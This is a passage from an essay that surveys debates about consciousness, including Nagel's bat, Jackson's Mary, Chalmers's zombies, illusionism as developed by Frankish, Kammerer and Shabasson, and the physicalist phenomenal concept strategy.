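Even the second stage may not be enough. Miller (2014) argues in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness* that scientists want to know which brain activity constitutes experience, but have no evident way to distinguish it from activity that merely correlates with experience. Similarly, a television's picture vanishes when the power is cut and returns when it is restored, even though the power supply doesn't constitute the picture.

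Some newer research compares similarities between experiences with similarities between patterns of neural activity. If the two match, we might be able to explain why some experiences are more alike than others. Chalmers welcomes such results, and expects the structure of experience to mirror the structure of information in the brain. But these results describe how experiences relate to one another, and a critic can still ask why any of them feels like anything at all.

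### The bat

In his 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", the philosopher Thomas Nagel considered bats, which find their way by making high-pitched sounds and listening for the echoes. He assumed that bats have experiences. We can study their echolocation in detail, and we can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in our mouths. But imagining this only tells us what it would be like for *us* to behave like bats, and Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat.

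Nagel's main point was that describing an experience more objectively seems to take us further from what we wanted to explain. When scientists explain lightning, they replace the way it looks to humans with a description that creatures with quite different senses could also understand. They can leave out the flash we see because it is only lightning's effect on us. An experience, however, is tied to the point of view of whoever has it, and a more objective description moves away from that point of view. Nagel didn't conclude that physicalism was false, but he thought we had no idea how it could be true.

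A physicalist can reply that learning about a brain state doesn't put you in that state, just as learning about digestion doesn't digest food. We should therefore expect to be unable to imagine a bat's experience even if it is entirely physical. This explains well why our imagination fails, but it is a weaker answer to Nagel's point about objectivity, because it assumes that being in a certain physical state feels like something to the bat.

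### Mary leaves her room

Frank Jackson uses a similar thought to argue against physicalism. He imagines Mary, a colour scientist who has lived in a black-and-white room and knows all the physical facts about colour vision. When she leaves the room and first sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson concludes that there was a fact she didn't know, so the physical facts are not all the facts.

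Broad had made a similar argument in 1925 about an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability, who could deduce everything about the structure of ammonia but not its smell. Chalmers also mentions Knut Nordby, a real Norwegian scientist in something like Mary's position. Nordby worked on the physiology of colour vision although his retinas had no cones, the cells that make colour vision possible.

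The philosophers David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains new abilities rather than knowledge of a new fact. She can now recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it. Someone who has read every book about cycling may still be unable to ride a bicycle, and we don't conclude that the books left out a non-physical fact.

Mary gains these abilities, but she seems to gain something else as well. Suppose she looks at one of several hundred similar reds in a paint shop. While she is looking, she knows what that exact shade is like, but a minute later she may be unable to pick it out or picture it accurately. So she can know what it is like without having the abilities. She can also wonder whether red looks like *this* to other people, and her guess could be true or false, which an ability can't be. A physicalist who accepts these objections can still say that Mary learns an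 old fact in a new way, because she has gained a new kind of concept for it.

Jackson himself eventually gave up the argument. In 1982 he held that the felt qualities of experience have no effect on the physical world. If so, the redness of Mary's experience can't be what makes her say "So that's what red is like!" or what convinced Jackson that she learns something. By the late 1990s he thought the argument must go wrong somewhere. He now holds that an experience is a way of representing the world, and that we mistake what it represents for an extra property of the experience. This led him to agree with Lewis and Nemirow that Mary gains an ability. His change of mind doesn't refute the argument, but he found the argument hard to reconcile with a plausible account of how we know about our own experiences.

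### Zombies

Bob's zombie twin would have the same attention schema and codes for colours as Bob, and would be just as eloquent about the hard problem, but would have no experience. Chalmers uses zombies to argue that experience is not physical:

1. We can conceive of a world that is physically identical to ours but contains no experience.
2. If we can conceive of such a world, then it is possible. (This step is highly contested.)
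3. If it is possible, then experience is not physical.

When Chalmers calls zombies "possible", he means only that reality could have been that way, perhaps with different laws of nature. He doesn't believe that zombies exist or that our world's laws allow them. The third step then follows from the physicalist claim that the physical facts fix everything. If that claim were true, God would have had nothing more to do after creating the physical facts. But if God could have stopped there and made a zombie world, adding experience took further work.

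Dennett rejects the first step because he thinks people who say they can imagine a zombie underestimate what they need to imagine. They picture a human body without experience, but forget that the zombie also has to keep track of its own states, reflect on its memories and worry about whether it is conscious. He argues that someone who imagined all of this would see that nothing was missing. This is a fair warning, since nobody can picture a working brain in detail. However, everything Dennett adds to the picture is a function, so he needs a reason to think that enough functions would amount to experience. He hasn't found a contradiction in the idea of a zombie, as there is in the idea of a round square.

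The philosopher Philip Goff discusses a stranger case in Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought*. If the same behaviour could accompany different feelings, we should also be able to conceive of people who behave exactly as we do but feel pleasure when we feel pain. A knife wound would feel wonderful to them, and that feeling would make them scream and run away. Eating would be agony, which would make them eat more. This seems like nonsense, like Schwarz's world where everyone's experience runs two hours late. Evolution can't explain why we aren't like these people, because they would avoid injury and have children just as successfully as we do.

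One could conclude that Dennett was right and that we should never have separated feelings from functions. Goff instead thinks we must also explain why our feelings make sense of our behaviour, and he suggests there may be laws of nature that work towards future goals. That is a great deal to accept just to keep the claim that zombies are possible. It seems more reasonable to treat the oddness of these cases as some evidence that more than a brute law connects pain to avoidance.

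The second step has troubled more philosophers. Before chemists discovered what water is made of, people could coherently suppose that it wasn't H₂O. But water is H₂O, so according to Kripke there is no possible world in which it isn't. Many physicalists think zombies are also conceivable but impossible. On their view, we can conceive of zombies because our concepts of brain states and experiences are different, even though both apply to the same thing.

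Chalmers has two replies. First, someone who imagines that water isn't H₂O is misdescribing a possible world where a different clear liquid fills the lakes. Second, someone who knew all the physical facts could work out that the liquid in our lakes is H₂O and could no longer coherently suppose otherwise, whereas zombies seem to remain conceivable however much physics we know. He therefore thinks a physicalist who identifies experience with a brain state has to accept a basic principle that nothing else explains. Elsewhere in science, we would call such a principle a law connecting two different things.

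This shows that the comparison with water is imperfect, but not that everything we can coherently conceive of is possible. Frankish has used the same step from conceivability to possibility to argue for physicalism. We also seem able to conceive of a world that contains only the physical things in our world and in which people are conscious. If that world is possible, physical facts can be enough for experience, and zombies are impossible. That world and the zombie world can't both be possible, so at least one of them is impossible even though we seem able to conceive of it. Chalmers could answer that we don't really conceive of the purely physical world with conscious people, but physicalists say the same about the zombie world.

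### If something is left over

Chalmers accepts that physical accounts leave out experience, and concludes that experience is a basic feature of the world, like mass or electric charge. Nineteenth-century physicists couldn't explain electromagnetism with the mechanical concepts they had, so they treated charge as a basic property and looked for its laws. Chalmers proposes that we treat experience the same way and look for laws that connect it to physical processes. These laws wouldn't explain why experience exists, but physics doesn't explain why matter exists either. The comparison has a weakness, because physicists introduced charge to explain how things move, and Chalmers doesn't need experience to explain any movement.

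Goff traces the problem to the way Galileo designed physical science. In the 1620s, Galileo argued that the book of nature is written in mathematics, and that colours, tastes and smells exist only in perceivers' minds. Physicists could then concentrate on size, shape, place and motion, which mathematics can describe. Goff argues that the later success of physics gives us no reason to expect it to explain experience, because physics succeeded by setting such qualities aside.

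This weakens a common argument for physicalism, that science has explained everything else and will therefore explain experience too. But the history doesn't establish a permanent limit. Physicists have added many things to Galileo's list, including charge, and scientists often set something aside until they have the tools to study it. If the qualities we seem to find in experience are really codes like the robot's, then mathematics can describe them after all.

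The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks some property of the brain explains consciousness in a completely natural way, but that humans can't form a concept of that property. Introspection gives us access to experience but not to the brain. We can perceive the brain, but only as an object in space, and any concept we invent to explain what we perceive will also be about objects in space. Neither introspection nor perception leads us to the connection between the brain and experience. He compares our position to that of monkeys, which can't understand electrons. If he is right, consciousness will always seem miraculous to us, even though it has a natural explanation.

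McGinn's view is hard to refute, but he has to say what kind of property this is. If it is structural or functional, Chalmers's argument implies that even a much cleverer mind couldn't use it to explain experience. If it is something else, then McGinn agrees with Chalmers that the world contains more than physics currently describes. Horgan, in *David Chalmers Thinks the Hard Problem Is Really Hard*, reports that Chalmers has never been tempted by McGinn's pessimism, because we can't know there is no solution until we have tried very hard to find one. But Chalmers thinks a final theory might never give us an "Aha!" feeling, just as basic laws of physics don't.

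Whether that would matter depends on what an explanation is. Mckilliam writes in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* that philosophers of mind such as Levine and Jaegwon Kim think an explanation has to make something intelligible. Philosophers in another tradition treat explanations as things in the world that exist whether or not anyone understands them. If the second view is right, a correct theory of the brain could explain experience and still leave everyone feeling that it hadn't. A solution to the meta-problem would then have to explain that feeling too.

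A more recent argument, from DeBrota and List (2026) in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, challenges Chalmers as much as the physicalists. They point out that even a list of facts that included everyone's experiences would describe them from the outside. It could include the fact that Christian List is seeing a beige computer screen, but it would leave out what List expresses by saying "*I* am seeing a beige screen", which is true for him but not for someone looking at a tree. They take seriously the idea that reality contains such first-personal facts, and show that accepting it means giving up the view that reality is a single coherent world in which every fact simply holds. If more than one person is conscious, then "I am seeing a beige screen" and "I am not seeing a beige screen" are both facts.

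DeBrota and List describe three ways to avoid the contradiction. First-personal facts might hold only relative to a subject, though they would then arguably no longer be first-personal. Reality might be one world made of fragments that don't fit together. Or each conscious subject might have a separate world. Most philosophers instead deny that there are any first-personal facts. On their view, List's sentence "I am seeing a beige screen" just states the ordinary fact that List is seeing one.

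A good argument for the ordinary view involves two identical warehouse robots, A and B, that share a complete map showing where each of them is. Neither can use the map to plan a route until it has the information "I am robot A" or "I am robot B", which is not on the map. Nobody would conclude that the robots have experiences, or that physics leaves out part of the warehouse. DeBrota and List could reply that they mean facts about a *conscious* point of view, which the robots may not have. But then the word "I" doesn't distinguish List from the robots, and we still need to know why List's point of view comes with experience.

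## Illusionism: the view that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist

Illusionists think this last question rests on a mistake, because List's point of view doesn't come with experience in the sense the critics mean. His brain has states that guide what he does and says, and when he introspects, it misrepresents these states as having felt qualities that nothing has. On this view there is no hard problem, only the illusion problem of explaining why phenomenal consciousness seems to exist.

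### Three responses to an anomaly

The philosopher Keith Frankish gave illusionism its current name. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), he compares experience with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. If someone appeared to have this power, we could accept that it is real and revise physics to allow for it. We could also accept that it is real but explain it with known forces, such as electromagnetism. Or we could assume that it is a trick and try to find out how the person does it.

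Philosophers can take three positions on the felt qualities of experience. Radical realists, such as Chalmers, think these qualities are real and that we can't explain them without major changes to science. Conservative realists, who include most physicalists, think they are real and that something close to current science can explain them. Illusionists agree with radical realists that felt qualities don't fit into current science, and with conservative realists that we shouldn't revise science to make room for them. They conclude that felt qualities don't exist, and try to explain why they seem to.

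Frankish argues that scientists shouldn't make radical changes when modest ones will do, especially if the only evidence for a radical one comes from introspection. He also argues that if something resists physical explanation, or can be detected from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is that it doesn't exist. Arguments from zombies, bats and the explanatory gap would then support illusionism at least as well as they support dualism.

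The second argument is weaker than the first. We suspect that psychokinesis is a trick partly because we know conjurors can produce similar effects. Electric charge didn't fit into the physics of its day either, and physicists were right to accept it as real. How strongly an anomaly suggests an illusion depends on how well we can explain the illusion, and Frankish doesn't offer a detailed explanation. He presents illusionism as a research programme worth pursuing.

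Illusionism avoids a serious problem for radical realists. If physical causes are enough to explain everything the body does, a non-physical feeling has nothing left to cause. Yet most people think they pull their hand away from a flame because of how the burn feels. According to illusionists, the brain's representation of the pain causes such reactions, much as a story can make you cry although nothing in it happened.

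### Strong and weak illusionism

Many physicalists accept that introspection misleads us to some extent. They think pain really does feel like something, but that introspection makes this feeling seem private, indescribable and independent of everything else when it is an ordinary physical property. Frankish calls this weak illusionism. Strong illusionists deny that there is any such feeling, physical or non-physical.

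Strong illusionists think that introspection detects what Frankish calls quasi-phenomenal properties, which are physical properties that introspection misrepresents as felt qualities. Quasi-phenomenal redness, for example, is whatever property of a person's brain state usually makes them represent themselves as having a reddish experience. It could be a complicated mixture of neural properties, and there needn't be anything reddish about it.

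Chalmers and Frankish disagree about whether phenomenal consciousness exists, but they agree that only strong illusionism, which denies that it does, could dissolve the hard problem. Suppose a weak illusionist shows that pain seems private and non-physical but is neither. Pain would still feel like something, so we could still ask why a brain process should feel that way, or any way at all.

Frankish also thinks weak illusionism is unstable. He challenges its supporters to say what is left of a felt quality once they have taken away its privacy, its indescribability and its independence of everything else. If all that remains is a property that makes us judge that there is a felt quality, the view becomes strong illusionism. If something more remains, they still have to explain it. Frankish admits that physicalists can avoid this dilemma by accepting a permanent explanatory gap, but he prefers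 "an explicable illusion to an inexplicable reality".

Strong illusionists need to define consciousness carefully in order to deny that it exists. Closer To Truth's *Kammerer's Introspective Illusionism* quotes a 2025 paper on this problem by the French philosopher François Kammerer. He writes that experiences of pain, colour and joy "are not to be found anywhere in reality", and that we believe in them because we introspectively represent them. The paper's subtitle, "Sailing between Charybdis and Scylla", refers to the difficulty of choosing a definition. If illusionists define experience as something non-physical that we know infallibly, it is easy to deny, but many realists never believed in it. If they choose a definition that assumes less, they seem to be denying something obvious.

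The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has proposed an "innocent" definition of phenomenal consciousness. He gives clear examples of states that are conscious and states that aren't, and defines phenomenal consciousness as the most obvious feature that only the first group has. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, accepts that there is such a feature, but thinks it is the possession of properties that dispose us to judge, wrongly, that the states have felt qualities. So he agrees that people are conscious in Schwitzgebel's sense, but disagrees with realists about what this consists in.

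Frankish gives a similar answer when people ask whether illusionists think we are zombies. In the technical sense they do, because zombies lack only phenomenal consciousness, and illusionists think we lack it too. But he rejects the usual description of a zombie as completely dark inside. A zombie's introspection works exactly as ours does, so in his view a zombie has as much of an inner life as we do.

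### Four models of the illusion

Dennett compares consciousness to the "user illusion" that a computer screen creates. You can drag a file into a folder without knowing what happens in the computer's memory, where nothing looks like a folder. Although the icons describe the hardware poorly, they let you control it very well, so an illusion doesn't have to be a malfunction. Dennett adds that the brain has no screen and no user watching it. The illusion arises because many unconscious systems have limited access to one another, and it appears in what we say and judge about ourselves.

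The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compares sensations to the Penrose triangle, a drawing of an object that couldn't exist in three dimensions. Richard Gregory designed a real object that looks ungainly from most directions but like a Penrose triangle from one. Humphrey suggests the brain similarly produces a state that looks unremarkable to a neuroscientist but seems to have impossible qualities to the person introspecting on it. This would explain why nobody can find those qualities in the brain. He also thinks evolution favoured the illusion, because creatures with an apparently magical inner life take more interest in their own existence.

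Humphrey has since dropped the word "illusion" and calls himself a phenomenal surrealist. He thinks that sensations represent something real: how we evaluate what is happening to our bodies. Frankish suspects that Humphrey is still an illusionist, because surrealist paintings distort reality. This resembles Graziano's argument for "caricature", and the dispute again seems to be largely about which word to use.

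Pereboom compares introspection to colour vision. If apples lack the simple redness they appear to have, a sense can be wrong in the same way every time we use it. His "qualitative inaccuracy hypothesis" is that introspection is wrong in this way about experience, though he defends it only as an open possibility. He thinks the hypothesis seems less believable than the same claim about colour because we can check our eyes by moving around or using instruments, but have no similar way to check introspection.

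The philosopher Georges Rey explains the illusion as a projection. We start with a practical concept of pain, which connects sensory information about where and how much we hurt with how other people behave when they are hurt. When we reflect on both, we suppose that there must be a single simple thing that we feel in our own case and that makes other people cry out. An advantage of this account is that it helps explain why we are as convinced that other people are conscious as that we are, although we can't introspect their states.

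These models don't explain how a brain could represent a quality that nothing has. Levine and others suggest that when we think about what pain is like, the pain itself is part of the thought. Frankish replies that including something in a representation doesn't make the representation about that thing, just as adding iron filings to a representation wouldn't make it represent iron. He suggests that we represent such qualities by combining a general idea of a simple, directly known inner property with an ability to recognise particular brain states. Similarly, someone at a séance can use "that kind of ectoplasm" to pick out something real that isn't ectoplasm. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain where the general idea comes from.

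### Why illusionism is so hard to believe

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. People who measure the lines quickly accept that they are equal, even though they still look unequal. Almost nobody who is told that experience is an illusion accepts it as quickly. Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, argues that illusionists have to explain this difference, a task he calls the illusion meta-problem and Chalmers calls the resistance problem.

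Our belief in experience may be stronger than our belief about the lines, but Kammerer thinks this can't be the whole explanation. He is extremely confident that he has two hands, yet he can easily imagine that he is hallucinating them. But when he tries to imagine that he only seems to experience red, he can't form a clear idea of the situation. So illusionists have to explain why their view seems impossible, as well as why it seems false.

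Kammerer distinguishes the illusion of phenomenal consciousness from an ordinary mistake about experience, which we can easily imagine. In a well-known example, students initiating someone into a fraternity blindfold him, tell him that they are about to cut his throat, and touch it with an icicle. For a moment he judges that he is in pain when he only feels cold. But we can't easily imagine that everything seemed to him exactly as if he were in pain, although he had no pain at all.

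Kammerer argues in *Can you believe it?* that neither Pereboom's theory nor Graziano's solves the problem. Both can explain why introspection keeps misleading us after we have learned that its picture is false, but this doesn't explain why it seems incoherent to deny that phenomenal consciousness exists. The Müller-Lyer lines also keep looking unequal after we learn that they are equal, yet nobody finds it incoherent to say so.

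A solution would help illusionists defend their theory. If the theory predicts that it will seem absurd even if it is true, its apparent absurdity is not strong evidence against it. But the apparent absurdity isn't evidence for the theory either, because realists can explain it by saying that illusionism is absurd.

### Kammerer's theory of introspection

Kammerer's solution is that we introspect using an innate, unconscious theory of how minds work, which we also use to understand other people. He thinks this theory has four main principles:

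1. Things can appear to people, either correctly or incorrectly.
2. They appear because the person passively undergoes an internal state, which we call an experience.
3. A state makes something appear if it resembles that thing at least as much as any other state the person could be in.
4. We identify experiences by what they make appear. An experience of a rose is a state that makes a rose appear.

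Kammerer doesn't think these principles are true. In particular, he doesn't think anything in the brain resembles a rose in the required way. He compares the principles to mistakes in our intuitive physics, such as the idea that a force of "sucking" makes vacuum cleaners work.

Suppose we judge that Julie is experiencing a red rose. According to the theory, this means that she is in the state that most resembles a red rose in front of her. She could be in this state even if there were no rose, so we can easily understand how she might be hallucinating one, which is the kind of case the theory was designed to explain.

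Suppose it appears to Julie that she is having an experience of a red rose. By the third principle, she must be in the state that most resembles an experience of a red rose. But nothing resembles that experience more than the experience itself, so she must be having it. The theory therefore implies that experiences can't appear to someone who isn't having them. The same reasoning implies that every experience appears to the person who has it, since every experience perfectly resembles itself. These are the two main claims about self-knowledge that philosophers associate with Descartes.

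Illusionism therefore contradicts our built-in theory, and we can't make intuitive sense of it. Kammerer thinks we can avoid the contradiction by defining an appearance as a temporary disposition to believe something, which persists even when we learn that the belief is false. We can then say without contradiction that we are disposed to believe in experiences that don't exist. But the built-in theory is unconscious and keeps working whatever we decide to believe, so even committed illusionists still have the impression that they are conscious.

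The account handles the comparison with belief well. We think of judging as something we do, not as a state we passively undergo, so the principles don't apply to Bob's judgement that Canberra is in Australia. The third principle might also explain why experience seems non-physical, although Kammerer doesn't use it that way. If we implicitly expect an experience of red to resemble something red, no pattern of firing neurons will seem like a good candidate for that experience.

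However, Kammerer doesn't offer direct evidence that people have this theory. He says only that their having it would explain why illusionism seems incoherent. He points out that many philosophers since Aristotle have thought that experiences resemble what they are about, which suggests that the idea is natural. But this is weak evidence for an innate mechanism that applies the idea of resemblance to experiences themselves. With an ordinary theory of mind, we could predict what Julie will do just as well without considering how her experiences appear to her.

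Kammerer (2026), in *House of Mirrors*, an open-access book that Oxford University Press announced for October 2026, develops a framework called Meta-Cartesianism. It is also meant to explain why the illusion of experience is stronger and harder to grasp than any other. The name fits the earlier theory, which holds that Descartes was wrong about the mind but roughly right about how our brains represent it. The book considers what illusionism would mean for ethics and for the science of consciousness.

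### Shabasson's inference theory

Kammerer derives our sense of infallibility from principles about appearance. Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, instead treats it as one of three starting assumptions:

- **Introspective opacity:** we have no introspective access to the process that sorts our sensory states into types.
- **The infallibility intuition:** we feel that we can't be wrong when we judge how something seems to us.
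- **The justification constraint:** anyone who makes a judgement also believes, at least implicitly, that something justifies it.

Shabasson suggests that the second comes from how we check our judgements. If Bob doubts that a tomato is red, he can take another look. But another look wouldn't tell him whether it *seemed* red to him a moment ago, because he would only learn how it seems now. He has no way of checking the process in his brain that classified the earlier state, and no habit of trying to. According to Shabasson, he therefore feels that his judgement about how the tomato seemed can't be mistaken.

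When Bob judges that he is having a red feeling, he unconsciously reasons that he can't be wrong and that something must justify his judgement. A neural property produced the judgement, but he has no access to it, so he concludes that some other property is present. Shabasson calls this other property p-redness, and argues that it is what philosophers mean by the felt quality of red.

Shabasson then tries to explain why p-redness would seem to be like something. Bob must think of it as different from p-greenness, because a property that fitted both judgements equally well couldn't justify choosing one over the other. If the two properties differ, they must differ in what they are like. Because they seem to have no parts, Bob can't have noticed a difference in just one part, so he takes himself to have grasped each property completely and compared them. He isn't aware of this reasoning, so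 his knowledge of the properties seems direct.

This would account for the sense of revelation, which many other theories leave unexplained. But the last step isn't convincing, because people might reason as Shabasson describes but wouldn't have to. Drescher's gensyms and Shlegeris's colour program illustrate that a system can tell two simple items apart without taking itself to know what either is like.

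Beliefs are a problem for the theory too. Bob feels that he can hardly be wrong about whether he believes that Canberra is in Australia, and he has no access to the process that produces this judgement, so on this theory it seems he should infer that a special property justifies it. Shabasson could reply that Bob justifies the judgement by thinking about Canberra instead of looking inward. This is reasonable, but it adds to the three original assumptions.

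Shabasson points out that non-physical explanations seem unsatisfying as well. If someone said that p-redness is a non-physical property R and p-greenness is another, G, we could just as easily imagine that p-redness is G and p-greenness is R, or imagine a zombie that had both R and G. Shabasson explains this by saying that we don't represent what p-redness is like at all. We are only convinced that we do, so no property that a theory proposes could seem to match it. He thinks this is also why we can't describe p-redness, whereas we can explain how unicorns differ from leprechauns, though neither exists, because we represent them as having different features.

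His solution to the resistance problem is that the existence of felt qualities seems to follow logically from premises we can't doubt. We are confident that we don't live in a computer simulation like the one in *The Matrix* only because it is so unlikely, so we can still imagine living in one. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, we can also picture the lines both as unequal, which is how they look, and as equal, which is how they are. Illusionists, however, tell us to give up the quality we seem to find in experience without giving us anything to picture in its place.

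The persistence of the illusion is also a problem for Armstrong's comparison with the headless woman. Once you know about the black cloth, you stop believing that she has no head. Kammerer concludes that the illusion of experience can't be just a hasty inference from missing information, because learning about the mistake would then end the illusion. Shabasson agrees, and proposes that the inference in his theory happens in a part of the brain that our other beliefs can't influence. This proposal makes his theory consistent with the illusion's persistence, but he has little independent evidence for it.

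### Is an illusion itself an experience?

If you have an illusion of an apple, you have an experience like that of seeing one. An illusion of pain would then be an experience like that of being in pain, which is surely just pain. Karak (2024) discusses this worry that illusionism brings back the phenomenal consciousness it denies.

Frankish answers that a representation doesn't need to have the properties it represents. A description of a red apple can be in black ink, and a representation of pain doesn't have to hurt. In *Consciousness is not what it seems*, Frankish (2025) describes what the illusion would consist of. When Bob sees something yellow, the information spreads widely through his brain and affects his beliefs, memories, emotions and heartbeat. Following Dennett, Frankish thinks this pattern of reactions is the experience of seeing yellow. Bob's brain monitors the pattern without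 recording its details, so it seems to him that he is aware of a simple inner quality.

If there really were a display of felt qualities in your head, it would affect what you believed, said and remembered. According to Frankish, the illusion consists of all those effects without the display. The illusion doesn't need an inner viewer, because the effects can occur in many unconscious parts of the brain.

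Pereboom instead prefers to reply that the illusion of pain itself seems to have a felt quality, but that this is a further illusion. The series of illusions need not be endless, because introspection doesn't keep representing its own representations indefinitely.

Frankish's reply answers the charge of contradiction. But he asks us to imagine exactly what Chalmers would call a zombie, so a realist can imagine it and still think it lacks something people actually have. *Establishing Illusionism* (2019), which criticises how illusionists set up their view, reports that Chalmers accepts that strong illusionism is coherent. He still thinks strong illusionism is implausible and false.

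### Are seeming and being the same?

Searle argued that for consciousness, "the existence of the appearance is the reality". He meant that if it seems to you exactly as if you are having a conscious experience, you are having one. Searle is right if "seems" means "feels", but illusionists use the word in a functional sense, to describe what someone is disposed to judge, and someone could be disposed to judge that they are in pain without feeling it.

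Illusionists also point out that our judgements about our own experience are less reliable than we tend to think. If you stare straight ahead while a friend holds something up at the edge of your vision, you will have trouble naming its colour, yet many people assume they see the whole scene in front of them in rich colour.

Frankish discusses a harder case, based on Dennett's work. A car in a picture changes from red to green while the screen flickers, and you don't notice at first. If the felt colour in your experience changed when the car did, you were wrong about your own experience. If it changed only when you noticed the new colour, the felt quality seems to depend on your judgement, although realists usually think that we make such judgements because of the felt quality.

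Realists can accept the first answer, because someone who is wrong about the colour of part of their experience may still be right that they are having an experience. Kammerer makes this distinction with the icicle. Such cases show that introspection is fallible, which undermines one argument for realism, but they are not examples of someone who seems to have an experience and has none.

If people can be wrong, why do we trust them when they say that something seems yellow? Frankish compares such reports to a fire alarm that plays a recording of a voice saying that the alarm is going off. The recording can't be wrong, because playing it is part of what it is for the alarm to go off. Similarly, people's reactions to yellow things include a tendency to say that those things seem yellow, so a sincere report is part of the reactions it describes. This explains how a report could be almost guaranteed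 to be true without any direct knowledge of an inner quality, but it doesn't rule out such knowledge.

### The argument from pain

Chalmers's argument from the obvious is that people sometimes feel pain, but nobody does if strong illusionism is true, so strong illusionism is false. Philosophers call such arguments Moorean, after G. E. Moore, who thought he could be more certain that he had hands than of any argument that he didn't. Galen Strawson is just as confident, writing that people who deny experience "do seem to be out of their minds".

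An illusionist will ask what "feel pain" means. People who touch a hot stove are in a state that makes them cry out, pull away and want the state to stop. If feeling pain means being in such a state, then people feel pain and strong illusionists don't deny it, so the second premise is false. If feeling pain means being in a state with a felt quality, the second premise is true. But then the first premise is true only if some states have felt qualities, which illusionists deny.

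A realist can reply that the premise is still obvious in this second sense. Illusionists agree that it seems obvious, and theories like Kammerer's and Shabasson's predict this. In a 2022 paper quoted by Closer To Truth, Kammerer argues that realists must assume that illusionism is false to show that the premise has the kind of support their argument needs.

Martine Nida-Rümelin tries to avoid this problem by relying on examples instead of definitions. We point to cases such as being in pain or feeling sad and pick out what they have in common, without assuming any theory. Frankish accepts that the examples are real and have something in common, but he thinks they share a set of states and dispositions that create the illusion of a felt quality. We can't tell from the examples alone whether Nida-Rümelin or Frankish is right.

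She also argues that if being in pain and being aware of it are the same thing, there is no separate step at which the awareness could go wrong. In *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, Shabasson (2024) instead distinguishes the experience that most philosophers believe in from a person's awareness and knowledge of it. If these are separate, the awareness could exist without the experience. Frankish doesn't see how any physical state could reveal itself to a physical brain without the brain representing it, and representations can be wrong. He concludes that our sense of direct contact with pain is part of the illusion.

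Frankish also argues that direct contact wouldn't help realists much. Before Strawson can say, remember or even think that he is in pain, his brain has to represent the pain, and that process could go wrong. So even if he were directly acquainted with his pain, what he thinks and says about it could still be mistaken. This is a strong objection to anyone who thinks that acquaintance and thought are separate. A realist who thinks that the pain is itself part of the thought can reject it, which returns us to the dispute about iron filings. Beghetto (2024), in *The Realist Dilemma*, also concludes that realists can't show that we have a kind of infallible knowledge of experience that would rule out illusionism.

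At this point Frankish says he and Nida-Rümelin are "close to bedrock". She thinks we are aware of pain in a way that leaves no room for error, while he thinks all awareness depends on representations that could be wrong. Neither can persuade the other by appealing to how pain seems, because they disagree about whether that settles the matter.

So the argument from pain doesn't refute illusionism, but illusionists also haven't given realists a reason to doubt that they feel pain. Being able to imagine that a belief is false is not much of a reason to give it up. Illusionists need a positive argument, and the most important one is that a complete physical explanation of why we believe in experience would leave us with no good reason to believe in it.

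## Physicalist realism: one brain process thought of in two ways

Most physicalists think that people really do feel pain, that feeling pain is a brain process, and that it seems to be something else only because of how we think about it. The Rutgers philosopher Brian McLaughlin defends this view in an interview with the social scientist Tony Sobrado, *The Nature of Subjective Experience* (McLaughlin and Sobrado, 2026). He asks us to suppose that neuroscientists have found, for each type of experience E, a brain state N such that people have E if and only if they are in N. We would still want to know why the two go together. N might cause E, or a basic law of nature might connect them. McLaughlin thinks they go together because N *is* E. If he is right, it is a mistake to ask why N gives rise to E, because nothing gives rise to itself.

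### Identities people had to discover

It took chemistry to discover that water is H₂O, yet Kripke held that this could not have been otherwise. His argument applies to any identity:

1. Everything is necessarily identical with itself, so B is necessarily identical with B.
2. If A is B, then whatever is true of B is true of A.
3. So if A is B, A is necessarily identical with B.

Benjamin Franklin might not have been the inventor of bifocals, but only because the description "the inventor of bifocals" could have fitted someone else. Kripke thought that names of kinds, such as "water" and "pain", always pick out the same kind, even when we talk about what could have been. So if pain is a brain process N, then N could never occur without pain, and zombies are impossible.

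Pain still seems different from water. We can explain away the thought of water that isn't H₂O as a thought about some other liquid, but anything that felt exactly like pain would be pain.

Many physicalists therefore look for something unusual in our concepts of experience. A phenomenal concept is one we use to think of an experience by how it feels. Bob can think about the pain in his toe as the firing of certain neurons, as a textbook would, or he can attend to the throbbing and think *this*. According to McLaughlin, we could discover virtually no links between the two concepts by reasoning alone. No future neuroscience will change that, but two unconnected concepts can still apply to one property.

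In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) calls this approach the phenomenal concept strategy, a term from Daniel Stoljar. He thinks it is perhaps the most attractive option for a physicalist, though he argues that it fails. Its supporters have to show that our concepts have some special feature, that this feature explains why experience puzzles us, and that physics can explain the feature. They would then have a physical explanation of why we can't find one for experience.

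### Recognising a state from the inside

Suppose you keep walking past a certain kind of cactus and learn to recognise it. You can think "there's another one of those" without knowing any botany, although a botanist may have a theoretical concept of the same plant. In 1990 the philosopher Brian Loar proposed that phenomenal concepts are recognitional concepts like this one. But while you think of the cactus by way of something else, such as the experience it gives you, you think of pain by way of pain itself, so there is no second property for a dualist to call non-physical.

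On this account, Mary can't recognise the experience of red from the inside until she has had it. When she leaves her room, she can think "seeing red is *this*" about a brain state she had already studied, so she gains a new concept but learns no new fact. Zombies seem conceivable because you can recognise a state without knowing what it consists of. Carruthers and Veillet (2007) point out in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* that however much physical information you have, you can always think that all of it might be true and *this* feeling might still be absent.

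Polcyn objects in *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts* that Loar never explains why the two concepts should pick out the same thing. Papineau doubts in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts* that recognition can determine what a concept is about. If your concept of a cactus referred to whatever you recognised as fitting it, you could never mistake another plant for a cactus.

### "This" and "now"

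Someone who knew the date of every event in the history of the universe might still not know what time it is now. John Perry, Jenann Ismael and others think phenomenal concepts resemble "now" and "I", which philosophers call indexicals because what they refer to depends on who uses them and when. Before Mary left her room, she knew all about the brain state that red things cause, but she couldn't think of it as "the state I am in now". A physical description contains no "this" or "now", so it seems to leave open whether *this* is present, and a zombie seems conceivable. According to Heal, supporters of this proposal expect dualism to lose its attraction once we notice that our concepts of experience are indexical.

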